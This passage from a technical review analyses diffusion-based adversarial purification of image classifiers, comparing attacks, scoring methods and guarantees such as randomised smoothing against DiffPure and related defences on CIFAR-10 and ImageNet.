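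The increase in distance from the original image hardly depends on the attack. When Liu and Wei replaced the perturbation with random noise of about the same length, the distance rose from 1.00 to 3.60, almost the same as for attacked images. With DDPM, the forward process first moves an attacked image to a distance of 9.0, and denoising then brings it back only to 3.6. Purification reduced the distance only for much larger perturbations, such as random noise with a length of 8.0, for which the distance fell to 5.3.

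Projection would produce distances of about this size. At timestep 100 the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 per colour value. Projection keeps only the component of this noise tangent to the manifold, which has a length of about $0.17\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the manifold's dimension. The DDIM distance of 2.81 corresponds to $d \approx 270$, close to the higher estimates for CIFAR-10. DDPM's fresh noise adds a second, independent displacement of about the same length, so its distance should be $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 3.97. The measured value is 3.64. This calculation is crude because it counts lost or replaced fine detail as movement along the manifold, but it suggests that the measurements are compatible with projecting a noisy image onto the manifold and contradict only the claim that purification recovers the clean image.

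Liu and Wei also tested whether purified images are more robust because they resemble clean images as a group, as DiffPure's convergence theorem suggests. Purification reduced the FID between attacked and clean images, but raising the timestep of the reverse-only purifier from 20 to 150 worsened the FID from 0.150 to 0.201 while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. Distances in CLIP, a network that places images with similar content close together, did not track robust accuracy either. DDPM brought images closer to their originals in CLIP at timestep 10, where robust accuracy was 0.1%, and moved them farther away at timestep 150, where robust accuracy was 35.3%.

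### The same noise and different noise

Liu and Wei varied the input and the purifier's random noise separately. They took inputs from a neighbourhood of radius 1.004 around a clean image and measured how far the outputs were from their own centre. When every input received the same noise, the radius shrank to 0.241. When they fixed the input and varied the noise, the outputs spread to a radius of 3.282, and varying both gave nearly the same spread. The noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the differences between inputs.

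The purifier's noise acts like a gust of wind on a swarm of flies around one spot on the sheet of paper. The gust carries the whole swarm the same way, and the flies then drop onto the paper, just as the purifier removes off-manifold differences. They land close together but some distance from the original spot, and a different gust would have taken them elsewhere.

The directions in which the purifier moved the images are consistent with this. Their mean correlation was 0.93 for slightly different inputs with the same noise, but only 0.22 for the same input with different noise. Liu and Wei call the purified version of the clean image the anchor point. Each draw of noise has its own anchor point, and the purified versions of all nearby images cluster around it.

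Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation. They randomly added or subtracted 16/255 at every colour value of an image, repeated this five times, and averaged the purifier's output over ten runs for each version. They then compared these averages with the average output for the unperturbed image and mapped each colour value as one of three types:

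- purified, if the output never changed by more than 2/255;
- smooth, if it always changed by more than that and in the same direction, although the input had moved both ways;
- sensitive, in all other cases.

The maps contain many smooth locations and fewer purified ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that purifiers mostly weaken perturbations by redirecting them. They give no percentages, and ten runs are probably too few to identify purified locations reliably. If diffusion purifiers vary as much as Liu and Wei's ImageNet distances suggest, two ten-run averages would typically differ by four or five brightness steps by chance, above the threshold of two. Few locations could then count as purified even if the purifier removed the perturbation completely. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' results on a clean image are easier to interpret. Diffusion purifiers made structured changes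 even to this image, while blurring and JPEG compression left it nearly unchanged.

### Compression rate

Liu and Wei measure how strongly a purifier pulls nearby images together by its compression rate. If $f_\xi$ is the purifier with its random numbers fixed at $\xi$, the compression rate for a perturbation $\eta$ of the clean image $x_0$ is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}.$$

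A rate of 1 means the distance between two images is unchanged, and a rate of 0 means both map to the same output. Liu and Wei average the rate over random perturbations, which requires no gradients. For DDPM at timestep 100, the average was 0.231 and changed little for perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 16/255.

An exact projection onto a flat $d$-dimensional subspace would shrink random perturbations to about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of their original length. A compression rate of 0.231 corresponds to 164 dimensions, and DDIM's rate of 0.281 to 243. Both are again in the range of the higher estimates of CIFAR-10's dimension, although a real purifier shrinks many directions partially instead of keeping some and removing the rest.

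The next table gives each sampler's average compression rate by timestep and, below it, robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the purifier's noise.

| Timestep | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, compression rate | 0.552 | 0.420 | 0.299 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| DDPM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only, compression rate | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
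| Reverse-only, robust accuracy | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| DDIM, compression rate | 0.641 | 0.499 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
| DDIM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 15.6% |

Purifiers with similar compression rates have similar robust accuracy, even when their samplers and timesteps differ. For example, DDPM at timestep 150 and the reverse-only purifier at timestep 100 both have rates of about 0.20 and robust accuracies of about 35%. DDIM compresses less than DDPM at every timestep, as the Gaussian model's shrinkage factors predict, and it is also less robust.

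Liu and Wei explain the relationship in terms of how large a perturbation the classifier tolerates. If an attacker moves the image by $\varepsilon$, the purified image moves by about $\mathrm{CR}\cdot\varepsilon$ from its anchor point. The label stays the same if changing it takes a larger perturbation than that. Robust accuracy should therefore equal the share of images whose minimum successful perturbation exceeds $\mathrm{CR}\cdot\varepsilon$. They estimated these minimum perturbations for the bare classifier with a binary search over attack size.

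This calculation predicts robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. At timestep 100, using minimum perturbations measured at the anchor points, it predicts 26.0% for DDPM (23.7% under attack), 10.6% for DDIM (10.9%) and 40.9% for the reverse-only purifier (34.9%). The predictions are too high for the two purifiers that compress most. One likely reason is that the compression rate averages over random directions, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less. On ImageNet the calculation predicts 42.2% for DDPM, but an attack with approximate gradients had already reduced a similar purifier's accuracy to 29.5%. The compression rate is therefore better suited to comparing purifiers than to certifying one.

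If Shamir and colleagues' measurements are right, exact projection should have protected most images, so even 23.7% is lower than expected. Either their autoencoder missed some manifold directions to which classifiers are sensitive, or the diffusion model lets through part of the perturbation that projection would remove. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What compression leaves behind

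The compression happens almost entirely during denoising. The forward process adds the same noise to both images, so it leaves the difference between them nearly unchanged. For one reverse step, Liu and Wei derive an average compression rate of approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(1-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{n\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\nabla\!\cdot\epsilon_\theta\right).$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot\epsilon_\theta$ measures how much the predicted noise spreads outwards around an image. When it is positive, subtracting the predicted noise pulls neighbouring images together.

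As in the Gaussian model, the pull is strongest along low-variance directions. Liu and Wei followed a random perturbation through the reverse process of a trained diffusion model. The early steps compressed it at the rate they expected for off-manifold directions. In later steps, the compression weakened and the rate approached the value for on-manifold directions, which is close to 1. By then, the process had removed most of the off-manifold part and left the on-manifold part largely intact.

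This supports the projection account, but it does not independently show that the surviving directions lead to other natural images. Liu and Wei define on-manifold directions as those in which the model's score changes slowly, and the compression formula implies that such directions survive. The measurement shows that a trained model has both on-manifold and off-manifold directions and removes the off-manifold ones first.

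### When the attacker knows the noise

Robust accuracy depends heavily on whether the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers. Liu and Wei split it into two parts:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{robust accuracy with known noise}+\text{remainder due to randomness}.$$

To measure the first part, they fixed the random seeds so that the attack and the final test used the same noise. They regard only this part as genuine robustness. The "averaged" column below refers to expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over 15 draws of noise.

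| Dataset and attack | Noise unknown | Noise unknown, averaged | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, exact gradients, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, approximate gradients, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Clean accuracy was almost the same with fixed and free noise. The ImageNet test used only 200 images. Exact gradients required too much computation, so a stronger attack might lower the 29.5% figure.

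In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test, which they call the deterministic white-box setting. They revealed the forward-process noise and the reverse-process noise to the attacker separately to find out which one protects the classifier. The figures are for DDPM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the attacker averaged gradients over ten draws when any of the noise was unknown.

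| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Forward process only | 45.4% |
| Reverse process only | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Noise from either the forward or the reverse process provides substantial protection on its own, and reverse noise provides more. DDIM has only forward noise, and it lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. The theory that the forward process washes out the perturbation does not predict this loss, because the amount of forward noise is the same whether or not the attacker knows it.

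Without a purifier, the same attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, so the 16.8% and 23.7% that remain with known noise are a real but modest gain. Randomness accounts for less of the robustness than Liu and Wei's 48-point drop on CIFAR-10 suggests, because the 71.9% was measured under an attack that did not average its gradients. With 200 attack steps and 20 draws per gradient, Liu and colleagues reduced DDPM's robust accuracy with unknown noise to 41.0%, about 24 points above their result with known noise.

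### Why averaging does not find the best attack

Liu and Wei compared perturbations by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Perturbations computed for two different draws of noise had an average similarity of only 0.08. A perturbation that worked against its own draw rarely worked against another, and accuracy under such transferred attacks was 77.4% on CIFAR-10. When the attack was averaged over 15 draws, its similarity to the best attack for the test noise rose to 0.17.

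More averaging has limited potential. If perturbations for any two draws have similarity $c$, the average of $N$ of them has a similarity to the perturbation for a new draw of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c+(1-c)/N}}.$$

With $c=0.08$ and $N=15$ this is about 0.21, a little above the measured value. As $N$ grows it approaches $\sqrt c$, or about 0.28, so even unlimited averaging would leave the attack far from the best direction for any particular draw. Consistent with this, when Liu and colleagues increased the number of draws, the similarity rose and robust accuracy fell, but both changed more and more slowly.

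Liu and Wei propose a simple model to connect similarity with success, in which only the perturbation's component along one adversarial direction matters. The classifier makes a mistake once this component passes a threshold, so the successful directions form a cap around the adversarial one. They tested the model on a classifier without a purifier by rotating random perturbations towards the adversarial direction while keeping their length constant. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the interpolation, a sharp transition consistent with a cap. With the purifier, attacks more similar to the known-noise attack also left fewer images correctly classified. However, all the attacks with unknown noise had similarities of about 0.2 or less. They also reduced accuracy more than artificial perturbations with the same similarity did, so an attack can succeed in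 ways that the cap model omits.

### Training the purifier to remove more

Liu and colleagues conclude that purifiers are weak at removing perturbations and propose adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) to improve them. ADDT repeatedly searches for a perturbation that makes a fixed classifier mislabel the denoised image, then trains the diffusion model to recover the clean image despite the perturbation.

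Diffusion models expect Gaussian noise, so ADDT reshapes the perturbation before adding it. It draws a Gaussian sample of the same size and puts the sample's smallest value where the perturbation's smallest value was, the second smallest where the second smallest was, and so on. The result $\epsilon_\delta$ has Gaussian values arranged in the pattern of the attack. In rescaled coordinates, the training input is

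$$x_0+\sigma(t)\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\,\epsilon+\lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\right),\qquad \lambda_t=\min\!\left(\frac{0.03}{\sigma(t)},\,0.3\right).$$

Except at very low noise, the adversarial part therefore has a standard deviation of 0.03 on the diffusion model's scale, or about four brightness steps. Fine-tuning gave these results on CIFAR-10, where EDM is a newer type of diffusion model:

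| Purifier | Clean images | Robust accuracy, noise unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 88.4% → 88.8% | 42.2% → 46.5% |
| DDPM | 85.9% → 85.6% | 47.3% → 51.5% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% → 89.9% | 56.0% → 62.1% |
| EDM | 86.4% → 86.3% | 62.5% → 66.4% |

Robust accuracy also rose when the attacker knew the noise, so ADDT does more than make the attacker's gradients harder to estimate. Fine-tuning DDPM for just as long on clean images brought no gain, and neither did fine-tuning on perturbations designed to increase the pixel error instead of fooling the classifier. ADBM's training perturbations also helped little unless they targeted the classifier. On ImageNet, ADDT raised robust accuracy only from 46.9% to 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of about a thousand images.

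One can also strengthen the part of the robustness that depends on randomness. When Liu and colleagues added a random correction to DiffPure's reverse steps, robust accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 85.3%. ADDT achieved a larger gain in robust accuracy without this drop in clean accuracy.

### Should secret randomness count?

Liu and Wei describe the protection from randomness as gradient masking, a term for defences that hide useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For most CIFAR-10 images and any given draw of noise, a small perturbation exists that makes the purified image fail, but the attacker does not know which one. A defence that relies on this needs the noise to stay secret, and software generates random numbers from a seed that may leak or that a developer may fix for reproducibility. Earlier purifiers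 also seemed robust until somebody found a better way to compute gradients.

The opposing argument is that a defender can draw the noise after receiving the image, so even an attacker who knows everything about the model cannot know the draw in advance. The known-noise test therefore gives the attacker an advantage that a well-run system can prevent. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who had copies of 128 draws and knew that the noise would be one of them. An attack along the average direction over all 128 increased the classifier's loss much less than an attack on a single known draw. This was a one-step attack on 128 images, so a stronger search might find a better common perturbation, but the result suggests that the protection does not come entirely from poor gradient estimates.

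The disagreement concerns two effects that the term "gradient masking" conflates. First, an attacker who samples the noise only a few times gets a noisy estimate of the average gradient. More computation fixes this, so the robustness it seems to provide only reflects weak testing. Second, the perturbation that works best on average differs from the best one for a particular draw of the noise. More computation cannot fix this, so the resulting robustness is real as long as the noise stays secret and the attacker has only one attempt.

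An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new random purification each time. Suppose that 47% of purifications of attacked images lead to the correct label. If the same 47% of images are correct on every run, repetition does not help the attacker. But if each image is correct on 47% of runs, independently, the chance that it is classified correctly on all ten of ten submissions is only about 0.05%. The usual robust accuracy is the same in both cases. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that a diffusion purifier's outputs for one input differed visibly and that correctly classified images could fail on another run. For a weak purifier with nine diffusion steps, it estimated a worst-case robust accuracy of 14.1% after 100 attack iterations.

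Counting an attack as successful if the defense fails even once can overstate the danger to a system that accepts only one submission. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that scores based on one purification per image are highly unstable, even when the attack averaged its gradients over 20 draws. It recommends also testing each finished perturbation on 50 fresh purifications. Retesting perturbations from an earlier attack this way gave substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported, probably because some had succeeded only with a lucky draw.

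A defender can limit what an attacker gains from repeated attempts by purifying each image many times and taking a majority vote. Randomized smoothing, which can guarantee robustness within a stated distance, relies on such a vote. Liu and colleagues point out that the vote makes the prediction nearly deterministic, and that averaging over the noise can smooth out the steep directions found in each single draw. Ordinary purification uses only one draw, so it does not get this smoothing. Voting, however, multiplies the computation needed for every classification.

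Robust accuracy with secret noise is a legitimate measure for a deployed system, provided that the test averages gradients thoroughly and specifies how many attempts the attacker gets. Robust accuracy with known noise is better evidence about projection, because an exact projection would remove the off-manifold component whether or not the attacker knew the noise.

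## Robust accuracy against attackers who know the defence

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen from about 71% in 2022 to between 38% and 46% because researchers learned to attack the same purifier more effectively. Their main difficulty was computing the gradient through every denoising step.

### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

According to Kang, Song and Li (2023) in *DiffAttack*, the main obstacles for an attacker are an extremely deep chain of computations that may obscure the gradient, high memory use, and randomness. Memory use is high because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (May 2026), a test on a related purifier that takes 1,500 steps ran out of graphics memory after about 150 steps.

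Most early tests therefore used approximate gradients. The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure, solves a second differential equation backwards from the purified image, so it does not need to store the steps. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues used against PixelDefend, replaces the purifier with a simple function when computing gradients. Liu and Wei point out that BPDA assumes purified images lie close to clean ones, and they found by measuring the distances that this does not hold for diffusion models. The surrogate method computes the gradient through a purifier with fewer denoising steps. To deal with the randomness, attackers combine these methods with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over several draws of noise.

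Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation. It keeps only the image after each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time but stops graphics memory from growing with the number of steps. Thorough attacks are still slow. Li and colleagues calculate that theirs evaluates the diffusion network 400,000 times per image, because it takes 200 attack steps, each with 20 draws of noise, and each draw needs 100 denoising steps.

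A poor approximation of the gradient can make a weak defence look strong. *MEFA* reports results for a purifier based on an energy-based model, a network that assigns low "energy" to realistic images. The purifier changes each input to lower its energy. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% when the attack used BPDA's approximate gradients and 6.1% when it used exact gradients.

Supposedly exact gradients can also be wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) reports faults in the earlier checkpointing code it examined. In one, rounding made the backward pass evaluate the network at slightly different timesteps from the forward pass. In another, the code ignored how the attacked image affects the output through guidance. This omission matters most for MimicDiffusion, which relies on guidance alone. Its published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 92.7% and 92.3% for two classifiers.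 With the guidance included in the gradient, they fell to 25.8% and 27.7%, even when the defender took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2026

The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. WideResNet-70-16 is a larger version of the WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

| Test | Gradients | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
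|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | surrogate method | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | exact | – | 45.83% |
| *MEFA*, 2026 | exact | 43.53% | – |

Robust accuracy fell most when Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the attack's gradients with the surrogate method instead of the adjoint method. They also found that PGD with averaged gradients works better against randomised defences than AutoAttack does, even when AutoAttack averages its gradients too.

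Li and colleagues then used exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 draws of noise per step. Exact gradients are not enough without the steps and draws. An earlier attack with exact gradients, by Chen and colleagues (2023), had left DiffPure at 53.5%, which Li and colleagues put down to too few of one or the other. Doubling the draws to 40 or the steps to 400 changed their own result by less than the variation between runs, so this type of attack seems to have reached its limit. (If we compare their 45.83% with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, exact gradients seem to have gained only one percentage point, but these figures are for different classifiers. On the larger classifier the gain was more than five points.)

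The better attack also reduces the estimated benefit of randomness. In Nie and colleagues' tests, noise during denoising seemed to raise robust accuracy by 31 points, from 39.9% with a deterministic sampler to 70.6% with a random one. With 100 denoising steps, Li and colleagues measured 41.2% and 45.8%, a difference of 4.6 points. Nearly all of the earlier overestimate was in the figure for the random sampler.

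A long chain of denoising steps does not seem to help either. With the deterministic sampler, robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one. If a longer chain made the purifier harder to fool, and not just harder to differentiate, cutting it to one step should have reduced robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues ran the same attack on purifiers meant to improve on DiffPure. In this comparison, DiffPure with a five-step sampler had a robust accuracy of 42.2%. GDMP, the guided variant, reached 22.1%. *Purify++* reached 43.8%, compared with about 88% on CIFAR-10 in its own tests, which used a different attack.

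The 43.53% accuracy in the table comes from purifying each of 510 attacked images once. Averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications gave 41.8%, and a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes gave 42.8%. Averaging matters most in small tests. Three repetitions of the attack on the same 60 images gave 48%, 57% and 58% with one purification per image, but 55%, 57% and 58% with 50. Averaging also changes how strong older attacks appear. Kang and colleagues reported 46.9% for DiffPure, but a rerun of their attack in *MEFA* gave 61.6% when averaged over 50 purifications.

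### Can an attack steer the purifier?

Kassis and colleagues argue that better gradients expose a fault in the idea of projection itself. The usual case for purification assumes that the diffusion model knows the exact score. If denoising then starts from an image $y$, in rescaled coordinates, the random sampler returns an image $\hat x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(\hat x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\hat x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

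where $p$ is the distribution of natural images. The first factor rules out unnatural images, and the second favours those near the input. But a real purifier uses a trained network in place of the exact score, and an attacker can exploit the network's errors. According to Kassis and colleagues, an attack on the whole chain does this automatically. It pushes the score network into generating adversarial images, so the purified image need not be a natural image of the right class.

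The supporting theorem states that an adaptive attack optimises the entire reverse process. It writes the score network's weights as a function of the input and describes the attack as adjusting these weights. But a deployed network's weights are fixed, and the attack changes the network's output by changing its input. Without the claim about weights, the theorem shows only that the gradient passes through the score network, which would also be true if the network were perfect. An attack on an exact projection would optimise the whole chain too, yet every output would still lie on the manifold, so the theorem cannot show that projection fails.

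Low robust accuracy does not show that the purifier failed to project images onto the manifold. A purified image may get the wrong label because it is unnatural, which would mean that the projection failed. But the label may also be wrong because the attack moved the image along the manifold to another class, or because the classifier mislabels a natural image of the correct class.

The evidence is better for the more modest claim that the score network's errors matter. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on perturbations that target both purifier and classifier, as in ADBM, makes it more robust. *MEFA* also reports that purifying CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food still gave a clean accuracy of 82.8%, but a robust accuracy of only 7.7%. The same kind of model trained on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 35.5%.

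Liu and Wei's compression rates suggest that steering the score network explains only part of attackers' success. The rates come from random perturbations, which do not steer the network, yet they predicted robust accuracy under known-noise attacks on CIFAR-10 to within about six points. If most of the attackers' success came from steering, those predictions should have been far too high. The error was larger on ImageNet, so steering may matter more there.

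### Worst cases and majority votes

Kassis and colleagues also changed the scoring. Their attack runs for up to 100 steps, and the image is purified ten times after each step. In their worst-case score, an image counts as correct only if every purified version gets the right label. In their majority score, the defender purifies the image ten times and takes the most common label. The table shows both scores for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the larger classifier. DiffHammer is a 2024 attack designed to exclude misleading gradients from purification paths it cannot exploit. The last three rows use the corrected gradients.

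| Attack | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Exact gradients (AutoAttack) | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

The worst-case score depends heavily on chance. BPDA is a weak attack on DiffPure, which keeps 72.3% accuracy against it under a majority vote but only 32.8% in the worst case. With up to 1,000 purifications per image, an image that fails on average once in 200 tries has up to a 99% chance of failing at least once. The worst-case score is a fair measure for a spam filter that anyone can query without limit, but a much weaker measure of how well the purifier removes perturbations.

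The majority score is closer to that question, and by this score DiffPure's 38% to 40% is near the 42% to 43% in *MEFA*, even though the classifiers, attacks and code were different. The test used 256 images, so each figure has a standard error of about three points. The headline results for DiffPure, 17% and 42%, therefore differ mostly because they measure different things.

The improvement attributed to corrected gradients may also be smaller than it looks. Kassis and colleagues report that, with a single purification, their attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, from the 62.11% measured by Liu and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues reported 56.0% for ordinary DiffPure and 62.1% for a version fine-tuned to resist attacks, so the comparison may use the wrong starting point. Even so, the attack by Kassis and colleagues reached 48% in only ten steps, while earlier attacks had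 used up to 100.

Kassis and colleagues take the table as confirmation of their theorem, because attacks designed for diffusion purifiers should bring no benefit if exact gradients already steer the purifier. The evidence is mixed. DiffHammer did worse than the plain attack on GDMP under a majority vote, and DiffAttack did worse on one ImageNet classifier, where robust accuracy was 42.2% against 32.8% under the plain attack. Against DiffPure in the worst case, though, DiffHammer left 26 of 256 images correctly classified, while the plain attack left 44. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but a gap of 18 images is rather large for that explanation.

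### Low-frequency perturbations

Ordinary attacks change each pixel largely independently of its neighbours. Kassis and colleagues also tested perturbations that change neighbouring pixels together, which they expected the purifier's noise to hide less well. They limited the size of these perturbations using LPIPS, a network-based measure of how different two images look, instead of a norm. They set the limit at 0.05, based on earlier work, as small enough to go unnoticed.

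DiffPure almost completely failed this test, even with a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, with 128 votes per image, its robust accuracy was 2.7% with the smaller classifier and 3.1% with the larger one. On ImageNet it was zero for all three classifiers. GDMP's robust accuracy never exceeded 0.4%. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not help either, with a robust accuracy of 0.8%.

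These results cannot be compared directly with those at 8/255, because an LPIPS limit allows much larger changes to individual colour values as long as the image looks similar to the original. They fit the Gaussian model of denoising. Natural images vary most in coarse, low-frequency patterns, so even an accurate denoiser would preserve much of a low-frequency perturbation, and the defence could fail even if the attacker had not steered the score network.

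### Current results by dataset and attack

The next table collects the lowest robust accuracies for DiffPure from attacks with exact gradients. "All of 10" is the worst-case score.

| Dataset and limit | Classifier | Purifications that decide | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | one | 45.8% | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | average of 50 | 41.8% | *MEFA* |
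| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | majority of 10 | 38.3% | Kassis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | all of 10 | 10.2% | Kassis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | average of 50 | 77.7% | *MEFA* |
| CIFAR-10, LPIPS 0.05 | WideResNet-70-16 | majority of 128 | 3.1% | Kassis and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | average of 50 | 22% | *MEFA* |
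| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | average of 50 | 34% | *MEFA* |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | majority of 8 | 29.7% | Kassis and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | all of 8 | 12.1% | Kassis and colleagues |

The ImageNet results in *MEFA* come from 100 images, so each has a standard error of four to five percentage points. DiffPure's original figures for the same two classifiers were 40.9% and 44.4%. *NADD*'s 44% on ImageNet was measured with AutoAttack under a different protocol, so it is not directly comparable with these results.

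### Adversarially trained classifiers

At the usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, purification is clearly less robust than adversarial training. The best adversarially trained classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison, from 2023, has a clean accuracy of 93.3% and a robust accuracy of 70.7% under AutoAttack, compared with robust accuracies of 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM. The highest robust accuracies for fine-tuned purifiers, 62% to 66%, are still lower than the classifier's, and the attacks used to measure them may have been too weak. The adversarially trained classifier also gives the same answer every time for a given image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it.

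The 2023 classifier also relied on a diffusion model, which generated about 50 million images for its training. A diffusion model may therefore do more for robustness by generating training data than by purifying images, at least when the defender knows what kind of perturbation to expect.

The ranking reverses when the adversarially trained classifier faces a kind of perturbation it wasn't trained on. Trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, it kept 8.5% accuracy at an ℓ1 limit of 12 and 29.0% at an ℓ2 limit of 1. DiffPure, which was not trained on attacks, kept 44.3% and 60.8%. This is the best argument for purification, although the comparison leaves out classifiers trained on several kinds of perturbation.

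Purification also did better against attackers who cannot compute gradients. Li and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with three attacks that only query the system and one that reuses perturbations computed for the undefended classifier. The purifiers DiffPure and ADBM averaged 92.2% and 93.2%, while the best adversarially trained classifier averaged 77.8%. The paper reports 81.4% for that classifier, but unlike the purifiers' averages, this figure includes clean accuracy. Part of the purifiers' advantage may come from the attacks' weakness against randomness. Random changes in the output disrupt a search that compares outputs for slightly different images, but an attacker willing to make more queries could average over repeated ones.

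### Guarantees from denoised smoothing

All the figures so far are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that a share $p>\tfrac12$ of all possible noisy copies gets the correct label. An attacker who adds $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|$. Of all the regions that could contain a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most from such a shift is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. After the shift it still contains a share of

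$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This is above one half, so the vote stays correct, for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|< s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

An ordinary classifier is poor at recognising noisy images, so $p$ would be low. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of the classifier, and a diffusion model can serve as the denoiser without further training. The right timestep is the one where $\sigma(t)$ equals the smoothing noise level $s$, after converting $s$ to the diffusion model's colour scale. For example, $s=0.25$ on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5 on the model's scale, which gives a timestep of about 145. Unlike in DiffPure, the defender knows the right noise level exactly, because the defender added the noise, and the choice of timestep does not depend on the size of the perturbation.

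The argument holds for any denoiser and classifier. It allows for the worst possible region, so it covers an attacker who steers the score network as far as the limit on $\|\delta\|$ permits. A better approximation to projection improves the guarantee only by raising $p$. For $s=0.25$, the guarantee extends to an ℓ2 distance of 0.32 if 90% of noisy copies get the correct label and to 0.58 if 99% do.

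Those distances are short compared with the perturbations in the usual tests. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. With $s=0.25$, a guarantee at that distance would require all but about two in a trillion noisy copies to be classified correctly. Nobody can establish this by sampling. Even if 10,000 copies in a row are correct, the defender can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is above 0.9993, which guarantees a distance of 0.80. With $s=1$, it would be enough for 96% of the copies to be correct, but the timestep would then be about 400, where the noise hides much of a CIFAR-10 image.

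The main practical objection is the number of samples the method needs. Li and colleagues consider it too slow for ordinary use. Kassis and colleagues add that its guarantees do not cover perturbations that are larger than the certified distance but still invisible. The low-frequency perturbations Kassis and colleagues use could well be of this kind.

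## Perturbations and images that projection handles badly

Even if nobody attacks the purifier itself, projection can fail because of the direction of the perturbation, the kind of image, or the information the classifier needs from it.

### Perturbations along the manifold

If a perturbation moves a clean image $x_0$ to another point $x_1$ on the image manifold, projection changes nothing, so the classifier gives the same label as it would without the purifier. A better purifier would not help, because $x_1$ could also be an ordinary photograph, and the purifier would receive the same pixels in both cases. If it moved the attacked image back to $x_0$, it would also replace the ordinary photograph with $x_0$. To make such replacements only where they are harmless, the purifier would have to distinguish the differences between images that affect the label from those that don't, which is what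 the classifier is for.

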